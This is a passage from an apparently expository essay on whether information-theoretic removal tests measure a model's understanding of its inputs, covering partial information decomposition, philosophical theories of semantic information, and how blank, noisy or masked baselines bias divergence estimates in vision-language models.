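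In most cases the parts are harder to find. There are four unknown parts but only three amounts of mutual information, one for each input alone and one for both together, so one part needs its own definition. Suppose the photograph shows a cat or a dog, the caption independently reads "black" or "white", and the answer gives both the animal and the color. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two inputs provide about each possible answer, averaged over the answers. Here each input provides 1 bit about every answer, so the result is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though the inputs have nothing in common. A later definition by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues gives each input 1 bit of unique information instead, which seems more sensible.

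*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no partial information decomposition can have all three of these familiar properties of information: no part is negative, the parts follow a chain rule when the output has several components, and relabeling the variables without loss leaves the parts unchanged.

With three inputs, the parts can even fail to add up to the total. Suppose two inputs are independent coin tosses, the third records whether they differ, and the output repeats all three. The total is 2 bits, but *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, three of the parts are 1 bit each. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-input systems with identical parts but different totals, so no rule for adding the parts can give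 the correct total for both.

Researchers still use the two-input version. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied Bertschinger's definition to 26 open models answering multiple-choice questions about images. They replaced either the image or the text with random noise to estimate what the other contributed. Redundancy and information unique to the image were small in every case. Synergy was high on a test of general visual reasoning and on one that asks whether objects are present. On medical images and on a test about relations between objects, synergy was lower and the text alone contributed more.

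The amount of information unique to the image is small partly because of the experiment's design. When noise replaces the text, the model receives the image without the question, so it has little basis for choosing the right option. The estimates also depend on how each model reacts to noise, and replacing an input with noise is neither conditional nor unconditional removal.

### Redundancy without influence

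The ignored caption has 0.531 bits of redundant information about the answer but no effect on it, so a decomposition of mutual information cannot serve as a decomposition of influence. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024) presents such a decomposition as a measure of causality. It defines redundant and unique causality so that, for each input, the two add up to the input's mutual information with the outcome, which would give the caption 0.531 bits of causality.

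Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues have a practical reason for relying on observations. Nobody can intervene in the stock market of 2008, and experiments on living brains or the climate can do harm. This reason hardly applies to a language model, because a researcher can change its inputs at will.

Jansma argues that a causal decomposition has to start from interventions. Jansma measures the effect of a group of inputs as the largest change in the average output that setting those inputs can produce, and defines the redundant effect of two groups as the smaller of their effects. The ignored caption has zero effect, so it has no redundant influence on this measure.

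Jansma tested the idea on a small language model that scores how positive a sentence is, adding two words to openings such as "this movie is". With "horribly bad", much of the negative effect was redundant, since either word alone would have produced it. With "really bad", the negative effect came from "bad" alone. "Not bad" showed a strong positive synergy, because the two words together reverse the meaning of "bad". These results match what a reader would expect, but Jansma acknowledges that the definition of redundancy is as disputable here as it is for information.

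### Different ways to be irrelevant

Raskutti and colleagues approach the disagreement by distinguishing five meanings of "irrelevant input". They apply these meanings to outcomes in the world as well as to the outputs of models. The table shows how they apply to a model's answer for three inputs from the examples above, assuming for the copies that the model averages what the two photographs show.

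| Sense of relevance | Caption that the model ignores | One of two identical photographs | Photograph, when the question is whether it agrees with the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: it has information about the answer by itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditional: it adds information to the other inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Predictive: the best available prediction gets worse without it | No | No | Yes |
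| Functional: the model's output depends on it for some inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal: setting it changes the distribution of answers | No | Yes | No |

The last "No" follows from the definition, which considers one input at a time and averages over the others. If the photograph is fixed as a cat or as a dog while the captions vary at random, the model still answers "same" half the time. The definition therefore misses an influence that depends on the caption. Raskutti and colleagues list inputs of this kind as causally relevant in their simulations, which does not fit their own definition. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues had already rejected average effects as a measure of influence because of the exclusive-or. Their measure compares outputs with the caption held fixed, and gives 1 bit.

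Conditional and predictive relevance agree in the table, but they can differ when the family of models is limited, just as usable information can differ from mutual information. In an example by Raskutti and colleagues, a linear model can predict the square of a number only if the square is one of its inputs, even though the number alone determines the square.

Some of these senses of relevance coincide under certain conditions. Marginal and causal relevance are the same if an experimenter assigns the input at random. Conditional and predictive relevance are the same if the family of models contains the true distribution and the expected score is best only when the reported probabilities are the true ones, as with the logarithmic scoring rule. For an outcome without noise, conditional and functional relevance agree if the function is smooth enough and the other inputs do not determine the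 one under test. The last condition fails when another input is a copy of the one under test.

Raskutti and colleagues do not regard any of the five as the correct one. The choice can have legal and moral consequences, because common definitions of fairness require a protected attribute such as race to be irrelevant in different senses. Demographic parity rules out marginal relevance to a model's decisions, while counterfactual fairness rules out causal relevance. A lender's model that never receives an applicant's race can still violate demographic parity if it uses features related to race.

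The classification determines only whether relevance is zero, not how large a nonzero value should be. For the model that ignores captions, the photograph is relevant in all five senses, but removing it changes the output by either 0.469 bits or 1 bit, depending on the substitutes.

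## The view that Shannon information is not understanding

Even when the divergence is an amount of information in Shannon's sense, many people doubt that it measures understanding. Their best-known authority is Shannon himself, who wrote in 1948 that messages often have meaning, but that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", which he treated as depending only on the possible messages and their probabilities.

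Shannon also generated text by choosing each word at random according to how often it follows the previous word in English. Short stretches of the result, such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this", read almost like English, although nobody meant anything by them. A source of such text still has an entropy, and a telegraph company could design a code for it just as it would for messages that people meant.

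### Three levels of communication

Weaver's essay in Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) separates three levels of communication problem. The technical level concerns how accurately symbols reach the receiver, the semantic level how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness level whether that meaning affects the receiver's conduct in the desired way. Shannon's theory applies directly only to the technical level, where a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information.

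But Weaver thought the engineering was relevant to meaning. A reader has only the symbols that arrive, so any limit on a channel also limits what people can convey through it. If a line delivers random letters whatever the sender writes, even a skilled reader cannot recover the message. Weaver expected that a theory of meaning would need only minor additions to Shannon's diagram, such as a "semantic receiver" that decodes each message a second time to suit its audience. This was optimistic, since more than seventy years later *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) still reported that no formal theory of semantic information was widely accepted.

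Weaver also noticed how hard it is to test for understanding. If one person asks "Do you now understand me?" and the other replies "Certainly, I do", the second person may have misunderstood the question. A footnote describes the horses of Elberfeld, which seemed good at mathematics until Pfungst showed that they were reacting to movements of the trainer's head. Their owner, Krall, responded by asking the horses whether they could see such small movements, and they spelled out an emphatic "No".

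A removal test on one of these horses would probably give a large divergence, because the horse answers correctly when it can see the trainer and presumably answers at random when it can't. Its answers depend heavily on the trainer, but this dependence is not evidence that it can do arithmetic.

### Relabeling the answers

The divergence cannot depend on what the answers mean. Suppose someone changes every "cat" in the cat-or-dog model's answers to "dog" and every "dog" to "cat". With the photograph, "dog" now has a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. Without it, both still have a probability of 0.5. The divergence is still 0.531 bits, although the answers given with the photograph are now mostly wrong if the animal is a cat.

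The same holds for any relabeling that gives each answer y a new name π(y) and never gives two answers the same name. If P′ stands for the relabeled distributions, then P′(π(y)) = P(y), and

Σ P′_x(π(y)) log2 (P′_x(π(y)) / P′_0(π(y))) = Σ P_x(y) log2 (P_x(y) / P_0(y))

Replacing each answer with a different nonsense syllable gives the same number of bits, because the sums before and after the replacement have the same terms, perhaps in a different order. Entropy reduction, specific surprise and mutual information are unchanged too.

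Swapping the two answers does change the log-score gain. If the animal is a cat, the gain falls from 0.848 bits to −2.322 because the answer key still lists "cat". Relabeling the key as well returns the gain to 0.848 bits.

The divergence is unchanged by every relabeling of the answers, including those that turn right answers into wrong ones, so it cannot distinguish a translation from a systematic mistake. Being unchanged by some relabelings would not be a problem, because a person who answers in Polish may understand the photographs just as well as one who answers in English.

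Grouping answers with the same meaning corrects for differences in wording but does not solve this problem. *Embodied Semantic Communication for Collective Autonomous Agents* (2026), a tutorial on communication between robots and similar systems, describes a theory by Niu and Zhang in which several words or images can express one semantic element. Semantic entropy is the uncertainty about these elements. For example, if a model answers "cat" and "kitty" with probability 0.45 each and "dog" with probability 0.1, the entropy of its answers is 1.37 bits, but the entropy of the animal named is 0.469 bits. The groups are still labels, however, and swapping them leaves the divergence between the grouped distributions unchanged.

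### Content as what a sentence rules out

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wanted a theory that was openly about meaning. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) defines the content of a sentence by the possibilities it excludes. Their example is a census that records only whether each of three people, A, B and C, is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four kinds, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results.

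They give two measures of the amount of content. If p is the probability that the sentence is true before anyone has collected evidence,

cont = 1 − p

inf = log2 (1 / p)

The table assumes that all 64 results are equally likely.

| Sentence | Results it excludes | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is male or female | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A is female | 32 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A is a young male and B is a young female | 60 | 0.938 | 4 |
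| A full description of all three people | 63 | 0.984 | 6 |
| A is male and A is not male | 64 | 1 | infinite |

They needed two measures because their intuitions about adding information conflicted. One intuition was that unrelated facts should add equal amounts. On inf each one adds 1 bit, but on cont the first adds 1/2, the next 1/4 and the next 1/8. The other was that two sentences together should never have more content than the sum of their separate amounts, which holds for cont but not for inf. For example, if a thing can be of 64 kinds, one sentence may narrow it to 32 of them and another to a set of 32 that shares only one kind with the first. Each sentence has 1 bit, but together they identify the kind exactly, which takes 6 bits. Partial information decomposition tries to isolate this kind of synergy.

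An ideal receiver who accepts a sentence sets the probability of the excluded results to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by p. Each remaining result becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence of the new belief from the old is log2 (1/p), which equals inf. For the sentence about A and B, the probability of each of the four remaining results rises from 1/64 to 1/4, so the divergence is 4 bits.

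The content of a statement depends on its meaning, since "A is female" and "A is young" exclude different results, but the amount of content does not. Carnap and Bar-Hillel require the probabilities to stay the same if one exchanges the people, exchanges the properties, or replaces a property with its opposite. "A is female", "A is male" and "B is young" therefore all have 1 bit. Relabeling also leaves the amount of information unchanged in Shannon's theory.

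The last row of the table has troubled philosophers more, because a contradiction excludes everything and so has the maximum content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, remarking that such a sentence "is too informative to be true". Their notion of information does not require truth, so a false sentence can contain a lot of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes Luciano Floridi's alternative, in which only true content counts as information. Floridi scores how informative a statement is as 1 − θ², where θ is its distance from an exact description of the situation. θ is 1 for a statement that is true in every case and −1 for a contradiction, so both score zero.

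A false statement can still be more informative than a true one. In the encyclopedia's example, a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false, but it is more informative than the true statement "There will be between 100 and 200 people".

Mathematical truths raise a different problem, because they exclude no possibility and so have no content on either measure. Yet a student who works out that 17 × 19 = 323 has learned something. Carnap and Bar-Hillel reply that their theory is about an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics, and they leave the information that an actual receiver gets from a message to a later theory. But understanding differs from one receiver to another, so a measure that is the same for all of them cannot show whether a particular person or model understood.

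### Dretske on knowledge and error

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain knowledge, and then meaning, in terms of information. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) begins by objecting that the amounts of information in two messages can be averaged, but their contents cannot. There is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. A theory of knowledge needs to identify the content of a particular signal.

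On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that an animal is a cat if the probability that the animal is a cat is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone. What the receiver already knows plays much the same role as the retained context. In Dretske's chess example, someone who knows that a knight must be on one of two squares learns where it is when told that it is not on one of them.

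The cat-or-dog model fails this test. Even if it is perfectly calibrated, its answer "cat" leaves a 10% chance that the animal is a dog. The answer carries 0.531 bits in Shannon's sense but does not carry the information that the animal is a cat.

Dretske has several reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two facts with probabilities of 0.91 each but fail to carry their conjunction, whose probability could be as low as 0.82. Information could also be lost along a chain of good copies, since two links that each work 91% of the time may together work less than 90% of the time. And someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

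The obvious objection is that no real channel is perfect. Dretske answers that every use of communication theory treats some conditions as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could break, but engineers still call a working voltmeter a noiseless channel. He concedes that deciding which possibilities to ignore is somewhat arbitrary. This defense works better for a good voltmeter than for a model that misidentifies one animal in ten under normal conditions.

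Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce a visit with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. A listener who believes the friend has arrived because of this pattern knows it, but one who would have believed it after any knock does not, even if the friend is at the door.

Removing the knock would not distinguish these listeners. Both believe the friend has arrived if they hear the agreed knock, and neither believes it in silence, so the divergence can be the same for both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to replace the agreed pattern with a different knock, which is a swap test. Only the listener who responds to the pattern will then not believe the friend has arrived.

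Meaning requires more than this, because information in Dretske's sense is always true and beliefs can be false. Dretske argues that a signal gets its meaning from the kind of information it has the function of carrying. A blue patch on a map means water even where the mapmaker made a mistake, because mapmakers use blue to indicate water. Similarly, a child who learns what a bird is from examples and corrections develops an internal state whose function is to indicate birds. If the child later points to an airplane and says "bird", that state misrepresents the airplane.

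Learning can leave it unclear what that job is. Every sample of water that a child sees also contains oxygen, so the child could in principle be learning to recognize oxygen. Dretske's test is to show the child things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust. Again the experimenter needs to vary the input, because removing it would not show which of its properties the child responds to.

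Dretske also argues that recognition involves losing information. To recognize the letter A, a computer has to discard the letter's size, color and slant. If it passed on everything it received, it would not have recognized anything. On this account, more information does not mean more understanding. A model that reproduced every detail of a photograph could have a far larger divergence than one that answered "cat".

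### Information that helps a system survive

Dretske's account depends on a history of learning or design. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a definition that depends only on how a system behaves in its environment. They count information as semantic if the system needs it to maintain its existence. They test this by scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings and checking whether the system then survives less well. This is a removal test that measures the effect on the system's survival instead of the change in an output.

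Moving rocks between fields does not make them crumble faster, so any information a rock has about its field has almost no value for keeping it intact. The same is true of a hurricane moved to another warm ocean for an hour. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter, and remembers where, is more likely to die if someone moves it to a random forest.

Scrambling everything shows only that some of the information matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore scramble as much as possible without reducing the system's ability to persist, and call what remains the semantic information. If an animal has the 1 bit it needs to know which of two places has food, and also has 1,000 bits of useless information about its environment, only 1 of its 1,001 bits is semantic.

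In their simulation, food appears in one of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and can eat any food within one step. Its information about the food is log2 5 = 2.32 bits. But it can eat at once if the food is in any of the three central places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or near the middle. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information.

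Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure the value of this information separately, by its effect on a system's ability to persist. They measure that ability by how low the entropy of the system's state remains, since a system that falls apart can end up in a vast number of states. Losing the information reduces the agent's ability to persist by 22.1 bits on this scale. The value of information can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

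Later work supports the idea that only some information matters for survival. According to the review *The Physics of Life* (2025), adding noise to a simulated forager's senses did not affect its survival until the noise reached a threshold. After that, survival fell steadily.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that define meaning by a goal someone else assigned to the system, such as maximizing profit or reducing prediction error. They argue that information useful for such a goal has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal, not for the system. The objection would apply to the log-score gain, since a researcher supplies the answer key.

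Their own definition is hard to apply to a language model. Answering a question about a photograph does not affect whether the model continues to exist, at least while it is answering, so the photograph would have no semantic information for it, however good the answer. A researcher could choose a longer period, in which developers withdraw models that answer badly, but the result would then depend on the developers. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops the emphasis on survival and counts information as semantic if it has causal power over a system's future. A photograph that changes an answer might then qualify, but this is close to the causal influence described in the previous section, which an input can have without being understood.

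Survival is also a poor guide to understanding in general. A bacterium uses information about food to stay alive, but few people would say it understands anything. A person can also understand a poem that doesn't affect how long they live.

### Copying and transformation

A model that simply repeats its input can produce a large divergence. *Decomposing information into copying versus transformation* (Kolchinsky and Corominas-Murtra, 2019) separates this case from others. It gives the example of animals with two alarm calls, one for a cat and one for a snake. A channel that delivers each call unchanged carries as much mutual information as one that always swaps them, but animals that use the calls to warn each other would do much better with the first channel.

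Their method splits the specific surprise of an input x into two parts. Let a be the probability that the output repeats the input exactly, P_x(x), and let b be the average output's probability for the same message, P_avg(x). Then

copying(x) = a log2 (a / b) + (1 − a) log2 ((1 − a) / (1 − b)) if a > b, and 0 otherwise

transformation(x) = D(P_x || P_avg) − copying(x)

The copying part is the smallest divergence an output distribution could have while repeating the input at least as often as the actual one does. Kolchinsky and Corominas-Murtra proved that this formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The first two are that the copying part cannot be negative and cannot exceed the total. The third is that a higher probability of an exact copy cannot reduce it if the comparison distribution stays the same. The fourth is that, for every value of a from b up to 1, some output distribution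 must count as pure copying. The split also works with other comparison distributions, including P_0.

For example, a list of 1,024 words might consist of 512 pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". A model receives one of these words, chosen at random, and is told to give its opposite. If it receives no word, it outputs one from the list at random.

| What the model does | Divergence (bits) | Copying (bits) | Transformation (bits) |
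|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the word | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Gives the opposite | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gives the next word in alphabetical order, returning to the start after the last | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Repeats the word half the time and gives the opposite half the time | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Picks a word at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The alphabetical row assumes that no word comes directly before its own opposite.) A model that only repeats the word gets 10 bits, the largest value possible here, without showing that it understands the word. This is visible in the split but not in the divergence alone. But transformation doesn't measure understanding either, because the model that follows alphabetical order gets the same score as the one that gives opposites.

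Unlike the divergence, the split can change when someone relabels the outputs, because it compares each output with the input. For photographs and words, which cannot be exact copies of each other, Kolchinsky and Corominas-Murtra make this comparison with a loss function, a rule for how far each possible output is from matching each input. A researcher could choose a loss function that is zero only for the correct opposite. The model that gives opposites would then get 10 bits of "copying" and the alphabetical model would get none, because the researcher put the meaning into the loss function by hand, as with the answer key.

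### What understanding requires

Philosophers who write about understanding usually mean something more demanding than naming an animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) mostly covers understanding the natural world and other people, and only occasionally understanding concepts or languages. A typical question is why magnets do not run down like batteries.

Strevens (2024) points out that knowing the correct answer to such a question is not enough for understanding, since a person can recite an explanation without grasping it. Philosophers disagree about what grasping is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* contrasts views that focus on explanation with views that focus on the ability to manipulate representations. A common idea is that understanding something means grasping what it depends on, and that a more accurate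 and complete picture of these dependencies gives better understanding. Someone with such a picture should be able to say what would happen if things were different.

Suppose a photograph shows a seesaw with a 20-kilogram dog at one end and a 5-kilogram cat at the other, each 2 meters from the pivot. Two models are asked which side will go down. One works this out from the weights and distances, while the other follows the rule that the side with the dog goes down.

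| Situation | Model that uses weights and distances | Model that follows the dog rule |
|---|---|---|
| No photograph | Even odds | Even odds |
| The original photograph | Dog's side | Dog's side |
| The dog moves to 40 centimeters from the pivot | Cat's side | Dog's side |
| A cardboard cutout replaces the dog | Cat's side | Dog's side |

A removal test compares only the first two rows, where the models agree. If they are also equally confident, they have the same divergence. Only the changed situations, which the experimenter could describe in words or show in new photographs, reveal that one model understands seesaws better. Even those would not establish that that model can explain its answer or apply the same principle to a crowbar.

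Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues against most epistemologists who had considered the question that understanding is a kind of knowledge, partly because luck can undermine both in the same way. On this view, someone who picks up the right explanation by accident, perhaps from an otherwise unreliable book, may not really understand. A removal test can show that the book changed the reader's answer, but not whether the reader was right by luck.

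Grimm also argues that understanding is not transparent, meaning that people can be mistaken about whether they understand. This is one more reason not to rely on Weaver's "Certainly, I do".

### Sensitivity as part of understanding

The best reply in defense of the divergence is that understanding requires sensitivity to relevant differences. This fits well with an account Strevens defends, on which people grasp a property if they can recognize instances of it, and grasp it better the better they recognize them. A model that cannot tell cats from dogs at all does not grasp the difference between them.

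If a model gives the same distribution of answers for every photograph, then every photograph's specific surprise is zero and the answers show no ability to recognize anything. So answers can demonstrate recognition only if they depend to some degree on the photographs. This is close to Weaver's point that no meaning can get through a channel that transmits nothing.

The condition concerns differences between photographs, but the usual experiment compares a photograph with no photograph. A model might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every photograph and 0.5 when there is none. The divergence between the two outputs is then 0.531 bits for every photograph, even though the model's answers do not distinguish one animal from another. A swap test would reveal this, because replacing one photograph with another would leave the probability at 0.9.

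Even with a swap test, the strength of the evidence depends on how often systems without understanding would pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of systems that understand seesaws change their answers when an experimenter swaps the animals' places, and that 60% of systems that don't understand them do too. Seeing the change then multiplies the odds that a system understands by 0.99 / 0.6, or 1.65. Seeing no change multiplies them by 0.01 / 0.4, or 1/40. On these numbers, failing the test is much stronger evidence against understanding than passing is for it.

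An experimenter can make a positive result stronger evidence by choosing changes for which simple rules give the wrong answer. Swapping the animals' places is a weak test because a model that follows the dog rule will pass it, so moving the dog towards the pivot is a better choice.

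## Whether the output without the input can serve as a prior

People who call the divergence information and people who call it causal influence disagree first about P_0, the model's output without the photograph. The first group treats P_0 as a prior, the belief of an observer who has not seen the photograph. The second treats it as the result of an intervention, so the researcher may choose what to put in the photograph's place.

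### Splitting the mean divergence

The average output, P_avg, splits the log ratio inside the divergence into two parts:

log2 (P_x(y) / P_0(y)) = log2 (P_x(y) / P_avg(y)) + log2 (P_avg(y) / P_0(y))

The next step is to average both sides over answers drawn from P_x, and then over photographs, weighted by p(x). The first term on the right becomes the mutual information. The second term does not contain the photograph, so only the overall frequency of each answer matters, which is P_avg(y). The result is

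Σ p(x) D(P_x || P_0) = I(X; Y) + D(P_avg || P_0)

The last term measures the mismatch between the average output and the output without a photograph. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The mean divergence therefore equals the mutual information only if the model's output without a photograph is the average of its outputs with photographs. For a fixed question, that average is over the photographs that could accompany the question.

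Suppose a collection has two equally likely photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 for the cat photograph, and "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9 for the dog photograph. When a blank image replaces the photograph, it gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01.

| Photograph | Divergence from the average output (bits) | Divergence from the blank-image output (bits) |
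|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Dog | 0.53 | 5.51 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 2.86 |

Of the 2.86 bits, 0.53 are mutual information and 2.33 are mismatch. The two photographs are equally informative about the answer, but the dog's score is about 26 times the cat's because the model outputs "cat" when given a blank image. The cat's score is lower than its specific surprise, so the mismatch can reduce the score of a single photograph even though it never reduces the mean score.

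The 5.51 bits also cannot be an amount of information in this collection. P_avg includes P_x with weight p(x), so P_avg(y) is at least p(x) times P_x(y). The ratio P_x(y)/P_avg(y) is then at most 1/p(x), and the specific surprise is at most log2(1/p(x)). For two equally likely photographs, that limit is 1 bit.

In a more extreme case, a model gives its two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for every photograph, and 0.1 and 0.9 for a blank image. The divergence is 2.54 bits for every photograph, but the mutual information is zero because knowing which photograph the model received doesn't help predict its answer. All 2.54 bits come from the mismatch between the output for the blank image and the average output for photographs.

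P_0 can also differ from the model's average output when it looks like a sensible prior. In the earlier collection, where nine photographs in ten showed cats, the model gave even odds without a photograph, and every photograph scored 0.531 bits. Of this, 0.211 bits were mutual information, and the other 0.320 came from the difference between even odds and the average output of 0.82 and 0.18.

The identity implies that the mean divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information if the removal method gives the same output whichever photograph the researcher removes. If three such methods give means of 2.9, 1.4 and 0.7 bits on the same collection, the mutual information is at most 0.7 bits.

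### Why only an average gives consistent probabilities

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, reached the same condition from the rules of probability. They compared 26 methods that explain a model by removing some of its inputs. They call a method consistent if the outputs with and without an input obey the rules of probability, including Bayes' rule, for some distribution of inputs. For a model that chooses among a fixed set of answers, they proved that only one output without the photograph is consistent with a given distribution:

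P(y | z) = Σ p(x′ | z) P(y | x′, z)

Here z is the retained context, and x′ runs over the photographs that could occur with it. The right-hand side is P_avg. Consistency only makes the output compatible with the stated distribution of photographs, which may differ from the real one, so a consistent output can still be wrong.

The table adapts their classification of removal methods to the case of a photograph and a question.

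| Method of removal | Distribution of photographs with which the result is consistent |
|---|---|
| Average over photographs that occur with the same question | The real one |
| Fill in photographs with a generative model | The real one, if the generative model is perfect |
| Train a separate model without photographs, or one model with photographs missing at random | The real one, if training finds the best possible model |
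| Average over the whole collection | The real one, if photographs and questions are independent |
| Use zeros or another default value | One in which the default value always occurs |
| Blur the photograph | None, because this is not a proper removal |

On this account, a blank image gives a proper prior only for an observer who expects a blank image every time, and who would therefore think a real photograph impossible. Blurring fails because a removal method must give the same result whatever the removed photograph showed, and a blurred photograph of a white cat is still mostly white. Lee and Hwang's visual information gain has the same problem, since it uses a blurred image as its baseline.

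Training a model with missing photographs works only if the choice of which photographs to omit does not depend on the data. If developers omit the photograph from half of the dog examples and none of the cat examples, "dog" is correct whenever the photograph is missing. The best possible model will learn to answer "dog" with certainty in that case, even if its average output with photographs is split almost evenly between dog and cat. Vision-language models may have a similar problem. They learn from a lot of text without images, but most of it probably never needed an image, and little of it contains questions about which animal is in a missing photograph.

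Training a separate model, such as Ethayarajh and colleagues' null model, avoids this problem. Another option is to train a small second model that sees only the question and predicts the outputs the first model gives when it also has a photograph. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the second model's best prediction is the average of those outputs, so it estimates P_avg without changing the model under study.

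Covert and colleagues accept Janzing's objection that averaging over related inputs can give credit to an input the model never uses. They suggest removing inputs in other ways when the goal is to learn how the model computes its answer.

### Information about the answer or about the animal

Covert and colleagues need a second condition to interpret the divergence as information about the correct answer. The model must be optimal, meaning that it outputs the true probability of each answer given the input. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. The condition is not needed to interpret the divergence only as information about the model's own answer.

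An input can provide much more information about a model's answer than the model's output provides about the correct answer. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs. For every photograph, the model gives one animal a probability of 0.9, and it favors each animal equally often. Its average output is 0.5 for each animal, and the mean divergence from that average is 0.531 bits, which is how much information the photograph provides about what the model will answer. Whichever animal the model favors, it is right only 70% of the time. Someone who sees its probabilities and knows its record therefore becomes only 70% sure of the animal, which reduces their uncertainty by 0.119 bits.

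A researcher who averages correctly can say that a photograph provided 0.531 bits about the model's answer. To say the same about the animal, the researcher would also have to show that the model's probabilities are right.

### What removal changes besides information

Most models need all their inputs to produce an output, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, so an input usually can't be removed just by withholding it. Every practical alternative also changes something else.

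| Method | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Shortens the input and shifts the positions of later words |
| Blank image | Gives the model a picture of a plain surface, to which it may react |
| Attention masking | Keeps the positions, but may put the model in a state that never occurred in training |
| Noise | Keeps the size and positions, but looks unlike any photograph |
| Sampled photographs | Keep the input realistic, but may not suit the question |
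| Training with missing inputs | Changes the model itself |

Researchers first studied these side effects in image classifiers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) review the earlier work in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Sara Hooker and colleagues showed in 2019 that small changes in how inputs are removed can produce very different explanations of the same model. Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2021 that such explanations often reflect the unfamiliar inputs rather than the model's reasoning. In 2022, Saachi Jain and colleagues described a systematic shift towards particular classes, which they called missingness bias.

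In a medical example from Sridhar and colleagues, a classifier correctly detects a tumor in a brain scan. When they black out parts of the scan that do not show the tumor, the prediction changes to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible.

They count how often a model predicts each class for damaged inputs and for intact ones, and measure missingness bias as the divergence of the first set of frequencies from the second. This is close to the mismatch term. The main differences are that the divergence is taken in the reverse order, only the most likely class for each input is counted, and part of each input remains.

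Sridhar and colleagues compared several remedies on eight medical datasets. Filling gaps in images and tables with average values, and dropping the missing words from texts, had inconsistent effects. Some models have built-in support for missing inputs, but this did not reliably help either, and it made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets. Their own remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a simple correction to its output. They fit the correction so that the output for a damaged input predicts the class the model chose for the intact one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

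A researcher could use a similar correction to estimate P_avg from a blank-image output, but would have to fit it to the model's probabilities instead of its chosen classes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every photograph, its chosen class is always "cat", so a correction fitted to chosen classes would learn to predict "cat" with certainty, even though the average probability is 0.9. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that their correction may overfit when there are very many classes, as in a language model's vocabulary.

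### Blank, noisy and absent images

Recent experiments on vision-language models show that the result can depend on how the input is removed. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) asked models to drive a simulated car by choosing to stop, slow down, go straight, or move left or right. They recorded each model's choice for real frames from the simulator, and again after removing the frame or replacing it with a plain gray image, random noise, or a different real frame.

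SmolVLM, a small open model, made the same choice with a gray image as with the real frame 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time with no image. A researcher would therefore conclude that the model hardly depends on its camera if they used gray images, but the opposite if they deleted the image. De Curtò and colleagues infer that the presence of an image matters much more to this model than what the image shows.

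Another model, Cosmos3, answered "slow" to gray images and "stop" to noise, though neither kind of image contains information about the road. Because the two answers differ, at least one must differ from the model's average output. Probably both do, since the model used all five actions on real frames.

MiniCPM-V-4.5 is close to the extreme case in which a model gives one answer to every photograph and another to a blank image. It chose "slow" for 142 of 144 real frames and "straight" for the other two, but always chose "stop" for gray images, noise and missing images. The entropy of its choices on real frames is 0.11 bits, so the mutual information between frame and choice is at most 0.11 bits. But if we treat the recorded choices as probabilities, the output for every real frame has infinite divergence from the output without an image, because the model never chose "slow" or "straight"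 when the image was missing.

A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL also stopped in all three cases, but its choices on real frames depended on the distance to the car ahead. The median distance was 5 meters in frames where it stopped, 27 meters where it slowed down and 33 meters where it moved left. The divergence from the gray-image output would again be infinite for many frames, so it would not distinguish this model from MiniCPM-V-4.5, but comparing each frame's output with the average output would.

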